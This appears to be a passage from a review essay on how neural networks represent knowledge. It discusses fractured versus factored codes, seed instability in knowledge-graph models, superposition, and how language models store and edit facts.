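Other researchers have found networks that behave the same but have very different codes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. A hidden unit's activity across all positions is also a picture, so a reader can see what each unit contributes.

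One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program varied the networks that drew them. The researchers converted this network to a standard layered form and trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network's units showed simple, regular patterns that followed the skull's structure, while the trained network's were disorganised. When the researchers varied single weights, the evolved network was far better at producing meaningful variations on the picture.

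They call the trained network's code *fractured*, meaning that it represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, meaning that things which ought to be independent affect each other. The ideal is a *unified factored* code. In the family-tree task, using the same generation unit for the English and the Italians is unified, using separate ones is fractured, and giving nationality its own unit is factored. Some of cybertronai's units responded to both branch and nationality, which is a step toward entanglement.

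Kumar and colleagues apply this to language models only by analogy. Their experiment also cannot show that the regular code generalises better, because a network that reproduces every pixel of one picture has no held-out facts to test. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) raises the related possibility that a network with a fractured code could perform perfectly on a fixed task but be worse at learning new ones.

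Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, found a way to encourage regular codes in ordinary training. They train a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and reward the first for activity that is easy to compress. Networks trained this way drew almost the same butterfly as a conventional network, but with more regular hidden patterns. On division modulo 97, which unlike the butterfly task has held-out cases, a small transformer with the extra reward and weight decay needed about a twelfth as many training steps to generalise as one with weight decay alone (the median result over eight random starts). Regular codes thus seem useful as well as easier to interpret, at least on this problem, and conventional training does not always produce them quickly.

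### Seeds in larger collections of facts

Most of the family networks are so small that their variation between seeds might not carry over to bigger tasks. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) tested seven kinds of model, each trained with five seeds, on three larger collections of triples. One of these collections, FB15k-237, has 14,541 entities and 237 relations.

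Average scores hardly changed between seeds, but individual predictions changed much more. RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, had a mean reciprocal rank that varied by only about 0.001 on FB15k-237, yet two runs shared an average of only 4.3 of their top ten answers to a query. Changing only the starting weights, only the order of the training facts or only the type of graphics processor produced differences of similar size.

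The arrangement of the entities varied as well. In DistMult, a bilinear model, two runs shared on average 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. This is far more than the 0.007 or so expected by chance among so many entities, though Méroué and colleagues take it as evidence of instability. The runs seem to learn partly the same neighbourhoods. Translation models, in which a relation adds a fixed vector, had the most stable predictions, with nearly eight of the top ten answers in common between runs. The type of model affected stability more than the source of randomness did.

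There is a similar disagreement about the largest networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one learns from text and another from images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that, after correcting for chance, the growth in overall similarity, as measured by CKA, mostly disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

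Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the trend. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, and the chance level of that maximum depends on the models. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed middle or final layer, the trend in CKA for language models kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether large networks agree about more than local neighbourhoods.

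### What a family tree leaves out

The main advantage of the family tree is the control it gives the experimenter. A researcher can compare every learned feature with the facts, remove every combination of six units, and train the network 200 times. Developers of a large language model can't list everything it has learned, and they seldom train it more than once.

Ordinary knowledge is harder in several ways. Most names have several tokens, and Wang and Sun's transformers stopped reversing facts when names had two tokens instead of one. Collections of real facts also have gaps. In 2015, 58% of the scientists in DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, had no listed field of expertise. Training text repeats some facts thousands of times and others hardly at all, which affects how easily a linear map can recover them. A language model must also store facts about millions of entities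 in the same weights it uses for grammar, arithmetic and other tasks.

In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026), language models' kinship reasoning also depended on how a family was described, whereas Hinton's relation units have no wording to vary. The paper described each of 500 generated family graphs in two ways. One version stated, for example, that Ben is a parent of Eric, while the other defined an invented word, "nuk", to mean "is a parent of" and then used it. The two versions differ in format as well as vocabulary, so the invented words may not be the whole cause of the difference in reasoning.

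A toy task also limits what an experimenter can find. Hinton looked for generation and nationality because he knew the family trees. A language model may have important features that nobody has thought of, and there is no complete list to check them against.

### Superposition

*Superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, is perhaps the clearest case of a toy result that researchers went on to test in large networks. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), Elhage and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to explain why some units respond to several features. Their toy network had to compress a list of feature values, most of them zero on any given input, into a narrower layer and then restore the list.

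Two features and one hidden unit are enough to show the idea. Let the unit's activity be $h=f_1-f_2$, where neither feature is ever negative, and let the outputs be

$$\hat f_1=\max(0,h),\qquad \hat f_2=\max(0,-h).$$

If $f_1=0.8$ and $f_2=0$, then $h=0.8$ and both outputs are exact, but if $f_2$ rises to $0.5$, $h$ falls to $0.3$ and both outputs are wrong. When each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both are active on only 0.25%, so these errors are rare. A purely linear readout does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

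*Scaling Monosemanticity* credits the toy networks with showing that superposition definitely occurs in some situations. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested a more specific prediction on language models. If a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions, the average squared overlap between feature directions should fall in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and so should the model's error. For example, two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, and doubling the number of dimensions halves the average squared overlap. Four families of open language models matched the predictions of Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model.

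Random directions would overlap at the same rate, so this match shows that the features are crowded but little about how training arranges them. In the 2022 toy networks, overlap mostly acted as noise. Those networks placed features as far apart as possible and used the nonlinearity to remove the remaining interference, as in the example above. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that networks handle overlap differently when features tend to occur together.

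A similar network was trained on data showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the names of the months formed a circle. Overlap between the codes for different words often helped this network. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same passages, so a code in which "December" slightly activates "Christmas" makes the right answer more likely. Researchers had already seen such clusters and circles in language models, and the earlier toy model did not explain them.

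Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement mainly in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. Keeping 10,000 words apart and filtering out the interference requires a sum of roughly 10,000. If the data varied in only 200 directions, projecting the words onto those directions would require a sum of 200. In a smaller experiment with 12 features that varied around a cycle, the same kind of network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

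*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) also found meaningful overlap between related features, in a fairly small set with human ratings. This relates to Hinton and colleagues' argument that the codes for chimpanzees and gorillas are useful because they overlap.

A unit that responds to several features is not enough to establish superposition. Shi and colleagues' survey notes that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions also makes single units respond to several features, even though there are no more features than units. The branch units in cybertronai's reproduction that also carried nationality may be an example. The person layer had six units and only a handful of known features to represent, so there was little need for superposition.

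The toy networks also just store features and read them back, whereas a working network has to compute new features from the stored ones. For some families of tasks, computing the new features provably requires a wider layer than storing them does.

### Where language models keep their facts

Early ideas about factual recall came from language models, and the toy tasks followed. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found that hidden units in a transformer's feedforward blocks responded to recognisable patterns in text and that each unit's outgoing weights favoured particular words. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, disturbed the embeddings of a subject's name until the model gave the wrong answer, then restored the original activity one place at a time. Restoring the middle-layer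 feedforward blocks at the last token of the name had a strong effect. They could replace a fact by adding a single outer product of two vectors to the weights of such a block, much as one adds a pair to an associative memory.

A successful edit does not prove that the model stored the fact in the edited weights, because editing weights that don't store the fact could also override the original answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers identified by Meng and colleagues' method did not reliably indicate the best layers to edit.

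Later results suggest that a model's activity at a name represents facts as attributes of the thing named. This fits both the edits and the linear maps that extract answers from the subject's representation. Qin and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such attribute "tags" for facts learned in training, but they found roles instead for facts given in a prompt.

This could reconcile the lookup account with the toy networks that keep facts in their embeddings. Colin is a single token in those networks, so one row of the embedding table can hold all his facts. Miles Davis's name has more than one token, so no single row of a language model's table belongs to him, and the model has to put the name together in its early layers before it can add his attributes. A feedforward block that recognises the assembled name and adds those attributes would play the same role as Colin's row in the embedding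 table. Ravfogel and colleagues' finding that answers become easier to read over successive layers is consistent with this, but it does not show which weights supplied the answers.

### How much a toy result can support

Superposition is one example in favour of toy tasks. By analysing a small network completely, researchers identified a definite mechanism and derived a numerical prediction, which they could then check in models too large to analyse that way. Toy tasks can also help rule out explanations. For example, wide networks can learn maps of graphs, which counts against the claim that organised codes arise only from a lack of space.

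The experimenter's choice of data can determine the result. Sparse, unrelated features led to codes that keep features apart, while real word frequencies led to clusters and circles. Each finding was correct for its own network, but researchers who generalised from the first to language models would have expected the wrong geometry. A network trained on random facts may keep each person's answers separate, as Ravfogel and colleagues found, whereas one trained on facts with family structure can learn shared features.

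Tests in large models are also less direct. The evidence is often a successful probe or a description that predicts when a feature is active. In their survey, Shi and colleagues rank both below an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on behaviour.

Support for the family-tree features is uneven. Generation appears in Hinton's network, in both close replications, in most of Baek and colleagues' successful runs, and among the main components of several language models. Results from small networks on three families support the cone. The strongest causal evidence in a language model comes from Qin and colleagues, who intervened on roles in families the model had just read about, but those roles mostly did not behave like positions in a global coordinate system. The corresponding test for the Kennedys would be to move one person's code along the generation direction and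 check whether the model then gives that person a different set of possible parents and children.
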